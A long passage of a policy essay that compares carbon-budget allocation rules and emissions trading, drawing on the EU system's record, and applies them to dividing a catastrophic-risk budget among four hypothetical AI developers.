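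Of the arguments for grandfathering carbon emissions, the harm of abrupt change applies best to AI, because it falls partly on people who didn't choose the risk. Customers who depend on A's models would suffer if A had to withdraw them overnight. An equal split of the budget would require A to cut its hazard by 91% and D by only 12%, much like Australia and Germany. That is a reason to let A's share start high and fall. But grandfathering only shifts the burden between developers, and A would still have to cut by 82%, so customers could feel most of the shock anyway. They might also move to another developer within weeks, whereas a country needs decades to replace its power stations, so the adjustment period could be much shorter than five years.

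The remaining issue is acceptability. Within one country, the government can impose a budget by law without A's consent, although A may lobby against it. Between countries, consent matters. Suppose A, B and C are American and D is Chinese. Grandfathering would give the United States 95% of the budget and China 5%. The American companies might accept that, but China would have little reason to. As Kamminga notes, developing countries have rejected grandfathering in climate talks for two decades. They also had the smaller present share of emissions.

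## Sharing by population, past use, means and need

Developing countries that rejected grandfathering have proposed other ways to divide the carbon budget. Some divide it by population, while others subtract each country's past emissions or consider its ability to pay and its people's unmet needs. *Implications of various effort-sharing approaches for national carbon budgets and emission pathways* (van den Berg et al., 2019) applied the main rules to a global budget of about 1,000 billion tonnes for 2011–2100, which gave at least a 66% chance of staying under 2°C. Grandfathering gave the United States about 160 billion tonnes, or thirty years of its emissions. Under the least favourable rule, its budget was below minus 300 billion tonnes.

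### Equal shares per person

The simplest alternative to grandfathering is

share = own population ÷ world population

Dividing the 130 billion tonnes left for 1.5°C equally among 8.2 billion people gives each person a one-time share of about 16 tonnes. The average person emits a little over 5 tonnes a year and would use this up in about three years. By the figures Knight used in 2013, an Australian emitted 18 tonnes a year and would use it up in eleven months, while a German, at 9 tonnes a year, would take twenty-one months. China would get about 22 billion tonnes, compared with 43 billion under grandfathering.

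Supporters of equal shares per person argue that the atmosphere belongs to everyone, and that nothing about a person justifies a larger or smaller claim to it. The German Advisory Council on the Environment used this rule to calculate Germany's carbon budget of 6.7 billion tonnes. Vågerö, Inderberg and Zeyringer (2024), who compared seven principles of justice in a model of Europe's electricity system, object that equal shares ignore differences in natural resources and wealth.

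Equal shares per person would also be very hard for some regions to keep to. Raupach, Davis and colleagues (2014), in *Sharing a quota on cumulative carbon emissions*, measured the difficulty as the percentage by which a region would eventually have to cut its emissions each year. They divided 1,400 billion tonnes of CO2, their estimate of what could still be emitted from 2013 with an even chance of keeping warming to 2°C. The world would have to cut its emissions by 5.5% a year. Under equal shares, Africa would have to cut by 1.4% a year and North America by more than 15%. The power stations, factories and vehicles already in North America, Europe and China would emit more over their working lives than those regions' entire shares. The three regions would have to scrap some of this equipment early, remove CO2 from the air or buy permits from others.

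### Counting past emissions

Many developing countries also want the division to cover the CO2 that countries emitted before anyone agreed on a budget. The rule is then

share = (world's past emissions + remaining budget) × (own population ÷ world population) − own past emissions

For Scientific American's *Wealthy Countries Have Blown Through Their Carbon Budgets*, Amanda Montañez and the climate scientist Piers Forster divided past emissions and the remaining carbon budget equally among everyone alive today. They added the roughly 2,400 billion tonnes emitted from 1850 to 2020, including emissions from deforestation, to the 500 billion tonnes that the IPCC thought remained in 2020 for limiting warming to 1.5°C. The total comes to roughly 360 tonnes per person. The United States, Russia and the European Union have emitted more than their shares, China is close to its limit, and India and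 Somalia have used far less than theirs. The magazine warns that the exact numbers matter much less than the differences between countries.

*Climate Fairness and Growth* (Hale, Halling and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, does a more detailed version for 162 countries. It compares each country's emissions in each year from 1850 to 2022 with what the country would have emitted if everyone in the world had emitted the same amount that year. It then adds up the differences and combines the total with the country's population share of the remaining 500 billion tonnes. (The printed formula counts the 500 billion tonnes once for every year to 2050, but the reported results make sense only if that amount is counted once.) Most advanced economies have strongly negative shares, and the negative shares add up to 282 billion tonnes.

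The economists then asked whether the other countries' shares would be enough for them to become rich. They assumed that incomes everywhere would reach the present average of advanced economies by 2050, and that emissions would rise with income as they have in similar countries. Some countries would have permits left over, 180 billion tonnes in all. Against that stood 1,073 billion tonnes of unmet demand, made up of

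- 586 billion by which other countries with positive shares would exceed them,
- the 282 billion of negative shares, and
- 205 billion that developing countries with negative shares would still need to emit.

The leftover permits would therefore cover 17% of the gap. They would cover 38% if technology spread instantly, so that every country got as much growth per tonne as advanced economies do, which Hale and colleagues call implausible. The gap is now wider, because the remaining budget for 1.5°C has shrunk from 500 billion tonnes to about 130 billion. The leftover permits would exceed the gap only with both a 2°C limit, which gives a budget of 1,150 or 1,350 billion tonnes, and the same instant spread of technology.

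The results depend on several choices that look technical, such as the year when counting starts. Van den Berg and colleagues considered 1850, the start of large-scale industry; 1970, when research on warming was growing; and 1990, when the IPCC published its first report. Starting in 1850 instead of 1990 gives China and India about 60 billion tonnes more each. Counting deforestation greatly reduces Brazil's share. The researchers polled one another on these choices and rarely agreed.

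Another choice is how much to discount old emissions. Hale and colleagues reduce an emission's weight by 2% for each year of its age, so a tonne from 1850 counts for about 3% of a tonne emitted now, and a tonne from 1990 for about half. Like the earlier study, they argue that countries that industrialise later have an advantage, because modern factories emit less CO2 per tonne of steel, and that some of the old CO2 has left the air. Carbon budgets are possible because warming depends on the total CO2 ever emitted, whatever the year, and the second reason fits poorly with that finding.

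Changing the unit can also change who owes most. *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon* (2026) measures historical debt as the dollar value of climate damage from emissions between 1960 and 2015. On this measure, carbon-intensive middle-income countries have built up a considerable debt. Rich countries suffer relatively little damage, but it has a high dollar value.

A negative share also has no obvious meaning, because a country can't emit less than nothing unless it removes CO2 from the air. *UNCASExt* (2026), a method for judging products and industries against global environmental limits, notes that theories of fair shares were designed to divide a scarce resource, not a duty to clean up, and that researchers have scarcely discussed how to divide such a duty. Positive shares can also cause problems. India could claim a share so large that using it would take the world well past its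 limit. Forster told Scientific American that India was in a sense entitled to its share, "but you can't burn it for the sake of the Earth".

### Means and need

A rule based on ability to pay starts from what each country would emit without any climate policy and asks richer countries for larger percentage cuts. In van den Berg and colleagues' version, a country with twice the world's average income per person makes a cut 26% larger than average, so 12.6% where the average is 10%. This corresponds to a cube root:

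percentage cut = average cut × (own income per person ÷ world income per person)^(1/3)

with a final adjustment to make the cuts fit the budget. The cut rises slowly with income because each further cut costs more than the last. China gets its smallest share under this rule, since its income is above the world average and growing. Measuring income at market exchange rates, instead of by what money buys locally, takes 48 billion tonnes from the European Union and 35 billion from the United States, and gives India 40 billion more. Vågerö and colleagues criticise ability to pay for considering only what a country can afford now and ignoring how it became rich.

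Greenhouse Development Rights, a rule that some climate campaigners favour, combines means with past emissions and need. It gives each country an index of responsibility and capacity, calculated from its past emissions, its income and how unequally its people share that income. The index sets how much of the world's total cut the country must make:

share = expected emissions without policy − index share × total cut for the world

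EcoEquity's *National fair shares* (2014) uses a similar approach, with an online calculator that lets users choose the weights for responsibility, capacity and development need. This approach gave the most extreme results of any rule that van den Berg and colleagues tested. China and India together get more than 80% of the world's budget, while the United States, the European Union and Japan get negative shares. Rich countries' emissions were already expected to stay level or fall, so subtracting a large part of the world's cut from them gives a negative number. The study also kept each country's index constant after 2030, which exaggerates the difference, since poorer countries will probably grow faster.

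A division by need can also reserve a minimum for everyone. *Historical Evolution of Global Inequality in Carbon Emissions and Footprints* (Semieniuk and Yakovenko, 2020) examines one such proposal, which would raise everyone's income to at least $2.97 a day and allow for the extra emissions. It also examines a cap that would require the billion highest emitters to come down to the level of the next billion. Inequality is measured with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone emits the same amount and 1 when one person emits everything. The minimum alone would bring the coefficient to 0.27, the cap alone to 0.32, and the two together to 0.07. Inequality between countries fell from 0.67 in 1980 to about 0.5 by 2010 and then levelled off. Semieniuk and Yakovenko therefore doubt that either plan is realistic and put more hope in a rapid switch to clean energy.

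### Blending rules and converging over time

Most practical proposals mix rules. Raupach and colleagues combine grandfathering with equal shares per person:

share = (1 − w) × (own emissions ÷ world emissions) + w × (own population ÷ world population)

The weight w runs from 0 (pure grandfathering) to 1 (equal shares per person). At w = 0.5, China's share is 25%, halfway between a third and a sixth. That would be about 33 billion of the 130 billion tonnes.

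Moving from grandfathering to the half-and-half blend raises North America's required yearly cuts by about 30% and lowers Africa's by about 70%. Africa emits so little that a small part of North America's share makes a large difference there. China would have to cut by about 8% a year under any weight, because its emissions were growing fast. Replacing emissions with GDP in the formula changes the results only moderately, since high-emitting countries are mostly rich.

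Gradual convergence has much the same effect as a blend. In the Contraction and Convergence example, a country kept two-thirds of its initial excess, as it would under a blend with w = 1/3. The formula makes the compromise visible, whereas an agreed date for equality can make the division sound fairer than it is.

In *Effect of discontinuous fair-share emissions allocations immediately based on equity*, Robiou du Pont, Dekker and colleagues (2025) object to any path that begins at present emissions, because a country that failed to cut starts higher and receives more. It gains again each time researchers update the path from a new starting year. They instead apply the equity rules immediately, which makes national allowances jump at the start. In an earlier version, *effects of emissions allocations and ambition assessments immediately based on equity*, they attributed most of the gap between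 countries' targets and the 1.5°C limit to the G7 countries, Russia and China.

No country could cut its emissions overnight by the amounts this approach requires, so rich countries would have to pay for cuts elsewhere. *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets* (Dekker, Daioglou and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fair shares imply payments between countries of $0.5 trillion to $7.4 trillion in 2030. The range is wide largely because the short-run result depends on which idea of fairness governments choose.

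### The budget as a bankrupt estate

Economists have a separate theory for dividing something too small to satisfy every valid claim, as when a bankrupt company's assets are split among its creditors. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to carbon, treating the remaining budget as the assets and countries' expected emissions as the claims.

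Suppose two creditors claim 50 and 100 from an estate of 100. There are three standard answers:

- The proportional rule pays each creditor the same fraction of its claim, so they get 33 and 67.
- Equal awards pays everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claimed. Each gets 50.
- Equal losses takes the same amount off every claim, with nobody going below zero. The claims exceed the estate by 50, so each creditor loses 25, and they get 25 and 75.

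Bandyopadhyay and colleagues propose a compromise between the first two. Each creditor gets a guaranteed minimum L, or their whole claim if it is smaller, and they then share the rest in proportion to what each is still owed. With L set at 25, the creditors get 37.5 and 62.5. This is a clear way to reserve a minimum for development in a carbon budget.

The four AI developers can also be treated as creditors. If their hazard stayed at its present level for five years, A would use 0.30, B 0.18, C 0.09 and D 0.03, a total of 0.60 against a budget of 0.105. The proportional rule gives the same shares as grandfathering. Equal awards gives each developer 0.026, slightly less than D's claim. Equal losses gives A the entire budget, because subtracting the same amount from every claim reduces B, C and D to zero before A's claim falls to 0.105.

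A guaranteed minimum of 0.010 would give A 0.044, B 0.030, C 0.019 and D 0.012. Claimants above the minimum can't gain as a group by moving claims among themselves, so A and B would get nothing extra in total by relabelling A's projects as B's. But a company could still gain by splitting in two. If A became two companies with claims of 0.15 each, it would receive two minimums and its combined share would rise to 0.048.

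Claims to a carbon or AI risk budget are less well established than creditors' claims in a bankruptcy. A court can check what a bankrupt company owes, but a forecast of a country's emissions is easy to inflate, and under the proportional rule a larger claim brings a larger share. If the claims came from the targets that countries set themselves under the Paris Agreement, the least ambitious governments would get the most. The equal awards rule resists inflation better, because a claim above the common award brings no extra share. Creditors are also owed their money, whereas nobody has promised AI companies the right to endanger the public, so governments need to decide who has a claim to an AI risk budget before dividing it.

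### Who holds the claim to AI risk

An equal share for each developer is the easiest rule to state. Each of the four would get 0.026, an average of 0.044% a month. A would have to cut its hazard by 91%, B by 85%, C by 71% and D by 12%. At their present hazards, A would use up its share in just over five months and D in more than four years.

This rule is also the easiest to manipulate. If A split into two companies, there would be five developers with 0.021 each, and A's owners would hold 0.042 instead of 0.026. If A split into ten, they would hold 0.081, about three-quarters of the budget. Governments could count companies with the same owners as one, as competition regulators do, but AI companies share investors, cloud providers and staff, so somebody would have to decide when two companies are separate. The rule also discourages mergers. C and D together hold 0.053 as separate companies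 but would hold 0.035 if they merged, even if the merger let D use C's better safeguards.

*Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, which seems to be the only published attempt to apply these rules to AI, suggests an equal share for each AI system. That would be worse, since a company could increase its share by copying its systems at almost no cost.

A more basic objection is that equal shares of the carbon budget are justified by the equal worth of people, and companies don't have equal worth in that sense. Nothing about A and D suggests that their owners deserve the same right to put others at risk. If the equality argument applies to AI at all, it applies to the people exposed to the risk, which is everyone.

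Dividing the 0.105 among 8.2 billion people gives each person a share of about 1.3 in a hundred billion. People can use a share of the carbon budget themselves, by driving or heating their homes, but almost nobody can use a share of AI hazard, so the right matters mostly because its holder can refuse to let someone else use it. A practical version would put the permits in a public trust, which would sell them to developers and return the money to everyone equally. Semieniuk and Yakovenko note that the economist James Boyce has proposed something similar for carbon, in which a government charges for emissions and returns the proceeds to the population equally.

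The payments would fall far short of compensating people for the risk. In the earlier example, half of all losses of control would end in a billion deaths, so a 10% limit would expose each person to about a 0.6% chance of dying. At the $10 million that US agencies are willing to spend to prevent one death, avoiding that risk is worth about $60,000 to each American, or roughly $20 trillion in total. Developers couldn't pay nearly that much, so the price of the permits would reflect what they could afford. Buying permits also wouldn't show that the public had agreed to the risk. The trust could let people who object withhold their shares, which would reduce the risk allowed. If 40% of people did so, developers would have a budget of 0.063 to buy, and the chance of catastrophe would be at most about 6%.

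Equal shares per person would be hard to negotiate between countries because Americans would hold only about 4% of the permits and Chinese people about 17%, so the American developer A would have to buy permits mostly from foreigners. Grandfathering had the opposite problem, since it gave 95% of the budget to the American developers A, B and C. The trust would also leave out people not yet born, who would bear much of the harm from a permanent loss of control, though its trustees could hold back some permits for them.

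### Past use, means and need among developers

Counting even one year of past use would change the developers' shares a lot. Suppose governments divided the budget equally among the four but counted from a year before the scheme began. The total to divide would be 0.225, or 0.056 each. A used 0.060 in that year, so its remaining share would be slightly negative, while D would have 0.050 left, nearly half of the budget available when the scheme began.

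The argument for counting past use against carbon shares is that old CO2 is still warming the planet. The hazard from a month that ended safely is mostly gone, so deducting it from A's share would not make anyone safer. A still earned money that year by putting other people at risk, and governments could reasonably ask for some of it, but they could do that with a tax, without changing who may add hazard next.

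Past decisions that are still adding hazard should count. If D published a model before the scheme began that adds 0.03 over the five years, governments could subtract this from D's equal share of 0.026. D would then have −0.004 and would have to buy permits to cover the deficit before it did anything new. If governments subtracted the 0.03 from the total instead, all four developers would have 0.019 each, so A, B and C would have smaller shares because of D's decision. The same rule could apply to stolen models, although a developer that had guarded its model carefully would have a reason to object.

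Means could justify either a smaller or a larger share. *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation* suggests giving smaller risk budgets to teams with advanced safety skills, which have the means to check their systems, and larger ones to early-stage projects, just as the carbon rule gives rich countries smaller shares. But a developer that lost part of its share whenever it became better at safety would have a reason to hide its skill or stop improving. The larger budgets would also go to the teams least able to tell how much hazard they were adding.

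The ability-to-pay formula can go wrong when applied to the four developers. Suppose that A and B each earn 27 times as much as D, and that C earns eight times as much. The cube roots of their earnings relative to D's are 3, 3, 2 and 1, so A and B must cut their hazard by 90%, C by 60% and D by 30%. C would get the largest share, 0.036, because it has a large starting hazard but earns too little to face the largest cut. B, which earns as much as A but causes less hazard, would get the smallest, 0.018.

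Governments might instead give more permits to developers that produce more benefit per unit of hazard. If A and B provide equally useful services, but A's hazard is 0.5% a month and B's is 0.3%, the same permits would support about 67% more service at B. This would favour skilled developers and encourage them to become safer. But assessors would have to estimate benefits as well as hazard, and companies would exaggerate both their usefulness and their safety. A market could partly replace these assessments, since a developer that earns more per unit of hazard can outbid the others, although what customers pay is only a rough guide to what society gains.

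A poor country has usually had to emit CO2 to generate electricity, but it can use AI models trained elsewhere without training its own. It therefore mainly needs affordable access to AI services, or part of the money from selling permits. A government may still need to train its own models if it fears losing access to foreign ones in a dispute, or wants models in languages that foreign companies neglect.

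Governments could reserve a tenth of the budget for countries without a developer. That would be 0.0105, or about 0.018% a month, roughly a third of the hazard D causes now. If twenty countries divided the reserve and used their shares separately, each would have almost nothing, so they would do better to found one developer together or lease their permits. If they lease them to A, the reserve gives them income but does not spread the ability to build advanced AI.

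### The four developers' shares compared

The table gives each developer's part of the 0.105 under the rules that divide it among developers. (Rounding means that the rows don't all add up exactly.)

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | 0.053 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| Equal shares per developer | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Half grandfathering, half equal shares | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.021 | 0.016 |
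| Guaranteed minimum of 0.010, rest by claim | 0.044 | 0.030 | 0.019 | 0.012 |
| Ability to pay, with the invented revenues | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.036 | 0.021 |
| Equal losses | 0.105 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The half-and-half blend gives A 37.5% of the budget, B 27.5%, C 20% and D 15%. Compared with grandfathering, it raises A's required cut from 82% to 87% and lowers D's from 82% to 47%. Applied to carbon budgets, the same blend similarly requires slightly larger cuts from North America and far smaller cuts from Africa. A's owners could still gain by splitting the company in two, because half of the budget is divided equally among developers, but they would gain less than under equal shares.

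Governments could reach the same result through gradual convergence, but each share would then depend on when the budget is used. Suppose shares move in a straight line from present use to equality over the five years. If the developers use the budget evenly, A gets 37.5%, as in the blend. If governments instead save most of the budget for later, with use rising in a straight line from zero, A gets only 33%, because its share is largest when the least budget is being used. A therefore has a reason to argue for using the budget early, whatever it thinks about the prospects for safety research.

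Governments could also use the blend to divide the budget between developers and the public, giving out half by present use and putting the other half in the trust. A would get 0.026 free, B 0.016, C 0.008 and D 0.003, and the trust would have 0.053 to sell. The free share could shrink over time as the trust's share grew, which would give A's customers time to adjust. A company's owners would gain nothing by splitting it, since neither share depends on how many developers there are. Each developer would then decide how many permits to buy and whether it would be cheaper to make its models safer.

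## Making the shares tradable

However a budget is divided, some parties can stay within their share much more cheaply than others. Cap-and-trade lets those parties cut more than they have to and sell the permits they don't need. Trading hazard is riskier than trading carbon, because assessors can only estimate how much danger a developer adds when it uses a permit.

### Two firms under one cap

Suppose a power company and a cement works each emit 100 tonnes of CO2 a year. A government limits their combined emissions to 120 tonnes by giving each 60 one-tonne permits. The power company can cut its emissions for €20 a tonne by switching from coal to gas, while cuts at the cement works cost €80 a tonne. If they can't trade, each cuts 40 tonnes, which costs the power company €800 and the cement works €3,200.

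If the two firms can trade, the power company cuts 80 tonnes for €1,600 and sells its 40 spare permits to the cement works, which cuts nothing. Together they still emit 120 tonnes, but the cuts cost €1,600 instead of €4,000. At a price of €50 a permit, each firm ends up €1,200 better off than without trade.

The government could have handed out the 120 permits differently. The table assumes the same €50 price, and a negative bill means a profit.

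| How the government distributes the permits | Tonnes emitted (power, cement) | Power company's bill | Cement works' bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 free to each | 20, 100 | −€400 | €2,000 |
| 100 free to the power company, 20 to the cement works | 20, 100 | −€2,400 | €4,000 |
| 20 free to the power company, 100 to the cement works | 20, 100 | €1,600 | €0 |
| All sold at auction | 20, 100 | €2,600 | €5,000 |

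When firms can trade permits, how much each one emits depends on its cost of cutting emissions, and the first allocation only determines who pays. This holds only if trading is cheap, neither firm controls the price, and next year's free permits don't depend on this year's emissions. If a market in AI hazard met these conditions, the choice between grandfathering and equal shares would matter to the owners of A and D but would have little effect on which firm added more hazard.

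### The European record

When the EU Emissions Trading System started in 2005, governments handed out permits before anyone had verified how much companies emitted. The first verified figures, in 2006, showed that there were too many permits, and the price fell sharply. Companies couldn't carry these permits into the next trading period, which began in 2008, so the permits were almost worthless by the end of 2007. Christoph recalls that critics declared the experiment dead.

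From 2008 companies could save permits for later periods, so a permit kept some value at the end of a period, but any surplus carried over too. Factories produced less after the financial crisis, and companies kept the permits they didn't need. By 2013 they had about two billion spare permits, and the price stayed below €10 a tonne for most of the next five years.

The EU responded with a market stability reserve, in operation since 2019. The reserve holds back permits from the yearly auctions when too many are in circulation and releases some when they run short. Since 2023 the EU has cancelled any permits in the reserve above a threshold, currently 400 million. Kefeli (2026), in *EU agrees to raise ETS market stability reserve allowance threshold*, reports that these cancellations have removed more than three billion permits, about three years of emissions at the system's present rate.

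The European Commission wanted to stop cancelling permits, so that the reserve could cover shortages as the cap falls. On 20 October 2026 governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to keep the cancellation rule but raise the threshold to 700 million. Both still have to adopt the change formally.

Free permits have also caused disputes. In the early years, power companies raised electricity prices to reflect the value of their free permits, since using a permit meant giving up the chance to sell it. Most have had to buy their permits since 2013. Factories that might move abroad still get many free, based on their output and on the emissions of the cleanest tenth of plants making the same product. In November 2026, negotiators provisionally agreed to give energy-intensive industries about 121 million more free permits between 2026 and 2030, according to The Brussels Times'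 *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances*.

Emissions covered by the EU Emissions Trading System fell by 1.3% in 2025 and have fallen by about half since 2005, according to the Commission's verified figures in Marine Link's *EU Emissions Trading System Sustains Downward Trend in Emissions* (2026). The target for 2030 is a 62% cut. The Commission credits the system with the whole reduction, which is generous. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, for example, attributes a 5.5% fall in emissions from the country's industrial plants in 2025 largely to a weak economy.

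Europe issued too many carbon permits even though emissions can be measured. An AI regulator would have to base its first shares on hazards that nobody has measured, so it would probably need a way to withdraw permits later. It would be easier to cancel permits before developers receive them, so governments should release them year by year.

### Proposals for AI permits

In the 2016 post *Risk Contracts*, each holder starts with a risk budget, 5 × 10^-12 in the sample rules, and subtracts the risk of everything they do. Before transferring any of it, the holder must also subtract the probability that the recipient will break the rules, so a transfer to someone unreliable uses up more of the budget. Any breach is counted as if it had destroyed the world.

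Suppose A wants to sell D 0.010 of its 0.053 and thinks there is a 1% chance that D will exceed its limit. A loses the 0.010 it sells and another 0.010 for the chance of a breach, leaving 0.033. If the chance were 5%, the deduction for a breach would be 0.051, more than the 0.043 A would have left after the sale, so the rules would forbid it. With the original budget, a seller would need a buyer whose chance of cheating was below five in a trillion. Nobody could show that about a buyer, so trades would be rare.

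The proposal was designed with AI systems in mind, since a developer has some control over whether the systems it builds keep to the rules. It also covers AI systems that build their own successors, each passing on the same fraction of its budget. If that fraction is a half, and one unit of safety work halves a successor's risk, then each generation needs one more unit of work than the last. Starting from one unit, ten generations need 55 units in total and twenty need 210.

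Under Christoph's cap on computing power, independent evaluators would set a multiplier for the number of permits each developer needs. If developer A's multiplier were 2 and developer B's were 0.5, A would need four times as many permits as B for the same training run, and could save money by improving its safeguards. Christoph compares the multipliers to the risk weights that determine how much capital a bank must hold. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the cap, and auction revenue would pay for auditors in countries that lack them. Christoph warns that developers could split up training runs to stay below the threshold.

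AI Futures Project also proposed a market in computing power in Plan A, a 2026 scenario. Countries would cap their total production of computing power and robots, auction permits, and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) treats this as equivalent to a tax on capital combined with a basic income. Companies would find the permits harder to evade than an ordinary tax because they would have to buy them before building anything.

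Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, want a market for a different purpose. They aim to reduce the energy that AI uses and help small companies and universities compete. Their "AI Allowances" would limit the electricity that companies use to run models for customers. Training would be exempt, because they think a cap on it would be harsh and would damage research. Each company would receive

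allowances = own computation × benchmark electricity per computation × assistance factor

where regulators could adjust the assistance factor, for example to reward clean energy. Efficient companies would have allowances left over to sell. In the model behind the proposal, a company's best amount of computation is

computation = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

where a is the cost of a unit of computation, b is the price of an allowance for it, and k describes how quickly extra computation improves results. With k = 1 and a = 0.01, a company without the scheme (b = 0) would use 10 units. An allowance price of 0.01 reduces that to about 7.

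The scheme wouldn't control catastrophe risk. It leaves out training, which causes the step hazard, and a company with more efficient chips could do more computation with the same allowances. The total number of allowances isn't fixed either, because a company that does more computation gets more of them. European factories also get free permits in proportion to output, but a cap limits those permits.

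### When a trade leaves the risk unchanged

Suppose C sells A permits for 0.010 of hazard. The total risk stays the same if

- the sale doesn't cause governments to issue more permits,
- C would otherwise have used the permits itself,
- A's failures overlap with other developers' failures as much as C's do,
- A's extra work doesn't make anyone else more dangerous, and
- the assessors' estimates for A and C are equally accurate.

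Even if C wouldn't have used the permits, selling them can't take the total above the budget. The same is true when risks overlap. In the earlier case where A fails whenever anyone else does, the chance of catastrophe is A's 5%. If D sells its 0.5% to A, the chance rises to 5.5%, still well within the 10% limit.

The other failures can push the total over the limit. Bornstein and Bedi describe credit programmes, in which any company that emits less than a baseline can sell the difference, so every new company adds to the total. AI Futures Project's limit of 1% a month per company would become a credit programme if companies could trade under it. A newcomer with a monthly hazard of 0.1% could sell the other 0.9% to a company already at its limit, which could then run at 1.9%.

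Errors in the hazard estimates are the most serious problem. Suppose assessors estimate A's hazard at a third of its true value and C's correctly, and C sells A permits for a hazard of 0.010. C would have added 0.010 by using those permits, but A adds 0.030, so the sale raises the true total by 0.020. The table shows the chance of catastrophe when the developers use the whole budget and A holds different shares of it.

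| A's part of the permits | All estimates correct | Only A's hazard understated threefold | All four understated threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half (its grandfathered share) | 10% | 19% | 27% |
| 60% | 10% | 21% | 27% |
| Three-quarters | 10% | 23% | 27% |
| All | 10% | 27% | 27% |

If the assessors understate everyone's hazard by the same factor, the budget is too generous, but trade does no further harm. If they understate only A's hazard, every permit A buys raises the total risk.

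A would probably buy permits, because a developer whose hazard is understated appears to need fewer of them for the same work. Suppose A and B could each earn $30 billion from a new model. The assessors correctly estimate the hazard of B's model at 0.010, but they estimate A's at 0.005 when it is 0.015. B can pay up to $3 billion for each 0.001 of hazard, while A can pay up to $6 billion and so outbids B. With permits for 0.010, A can release two such models, which add 0.030 of actual hazard. If the assessors had estimated A's hazard correctly, A could have paid only $2 billion for each 0.001, and B would have kept the permits.

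Insurance has a similar problem. In *Secondary Risk Markets*, a post on LessWrong, Alice wants to borrow a $1,000 camera and needs someone to cover the chance that she breaks it. Bob puts the chance at 5% and Carol at 9%, so Alice buys cover from Bob for $51, and Carol's higher estimate never affects the price. The post's remedy is to make Bob offer bets on the accident to others, so that Carol can push the price towards $70. This can't work for a catastrophe, because nobody would be left to collect on the bets.

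Governments can at least stop developers from choosing their own assessors, since each would pick the one with the lowest estimate. They can also require more permits per unit of hazard from developers whose estimates are less certain, much as *Risk Contracts* charges for unreliable buyers. If A had to surrender two permits for each 0.001 of estimated hazard, a threefold error would let it add 1.5 times the hazard its permits allow, instead of three times. Governments can also limit how many permits one developer may hold. In the table, a limit of 60% would keep the chance of catastrophe at 21% instead of 27%.

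### Computing power or hazard

Computing power is easier to check than hazard. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that developers can also estimate it before training a model, but calls it a weak guide to risk, partly because it doesn't reflect how people use the model.

A market in computing power is also likely to have more participants. Gupta reports in *AI compute has a governance problem* that three regulated exchanges have announced plans for contracts on the future price of computing power, though he thinks the rules for such trading have fallen behind.

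But trading computing power can raise the hazard even when every measurement is correct. In the earlier example, B has 50% of the computing power and A has 30%, and A's hazard per unit is almost three times B's. If B sells A a tenth of the total computing power, and each developer's hazard changes in proportion to what it uses, the combined hazard rises from 1% to 1.11% a month. Christoph's multipliers could correct this by making A surrender almost three times as many permits per unit as B. But setting them would require measuring each developer's hazard per unit of computing power, which is just as hard as measuring its hazard directly.

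A cap on computing power also discourages safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) starts from the same split of computing power as Gan's model, with only 5% for safety research. A cap counts every use equally, so a company might cut safety research first because it earns no money. With hazard permits, safety research reduces the number of permits a company needs later. Governments could exempt safety research from the cap, but companies would then have a reason to relabel other work as safety research.

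Computing power is still useful as a check on reported hazard. If a developer doubles its computing power and reports no change in hazard, assessors have a reason to look more closely. Governments could therefore issue permits measured in units of hazard and also require developers to report their computing power.

### Saving and borrowing permits

Letting developers save permits would help small developers most. In the earlier example where safety research halves the danger every year, an advance that uses 0.05 of the budget in the first year uses about 0.003 in the fifth. D's whole share is 0.005. If D had to use a fifth of its share each year, it would never have enough for an advance, but if it can save, it can make one in the fifth year. Saving also gives developers a reason to do safety research before improving their models.

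Saving permits within the five years leaves the total at 0.105, but developers could all use their saved permits in the same month, when their models are most capable. To prevent this, the monthly ceiling described earlier should also apply to saved and bought permits.

Saving permits beyond the five years would raise the limit for the next period. If developers carried 0.030 into a second period with its own budget of 0.105, that period's limit would rise from 10% to 12.6%. The chance of catastrophe over the full ten years would be no higher than if they had used all their permits in the first period. But part of the 0.030 might come from errors in the first estimates, as Europe's surplus did, and by then governments would have a better idea of how much risk to accept. They could let permits expire after five years, or let developers carry over only a fraction.

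Companies that hold many saved permits would also lose money when safety research succeeded, because developers would need fewer permits and the price would fall. A commenter on *Risk Contracts* joked that financiers would sell subprime contracts on asteroid strikes and lobby against asteroid defence. Governments could reduce this conflict of interest by limiting how many permits each company may save and barring financial firms from holding them.

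Borrowing from future years is harder to defend. If a developer used next year's permits now and caused a catastrophe, it would never have to repay them. If no catastrophe occurred, it could cite that as a reason to delay repayment. A developer that needs more permits this year can instead buy them from someone who has them.

### A market with four developers

In the example of the power company and the cement works, any price between €20 and €80 would have suited both firms. Competition among thousands of firms narrows that range, but with four developers the price would depend largely on which of them could wait longest for a deal.

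A could also buy permits to keep them from its rivals. D's share is a tenth of A's, so A could buy all of it at little cost and put D out of business. If A left the permits unused, the total risk would fall, but customers would have one fewer company to choose from. A newcomer would have to buy its first permits from future competitors, who would have a reason not to sell. Rivals could also infer a developer's plans from its bids, since a developer that suddenly wanted 0.010 would probably be preparing a large training run.

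Governments could avoid much of this by selling permits themselves in frequent small auctions, as the public trust would, and by limiting how many each developer may hold. But if B really were the safest developer, the 60% limit that protects people from errors about A would also stop B from replacing its more dangerous rivals.

A comment on *Secondary Risk Markets* describes a more basic problem with auctions. If governments allowed three AI training runs a year and sold the rights to them, the companies that expected to earn the most would win, rather than those that others thought least likely to fail. Hazard permits partly solve this because a more dangerous developer needs more of them for the same work, but only if the assessors can tell which developer is more dangerous.

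### Buying a right to endanger everyone

Trading has a strange consequence, which *Risk Contracts* raises at the start. Running an experiment that might destroy the world would be "totally OK as long as I can purchase enough of a risk budget". Many people would find that outrageous, even if they accept that companies may buy the right to emit CO2. A tonne of CO2 does a little harm, whereas using a hazard permit has a small chance of destroying the world.

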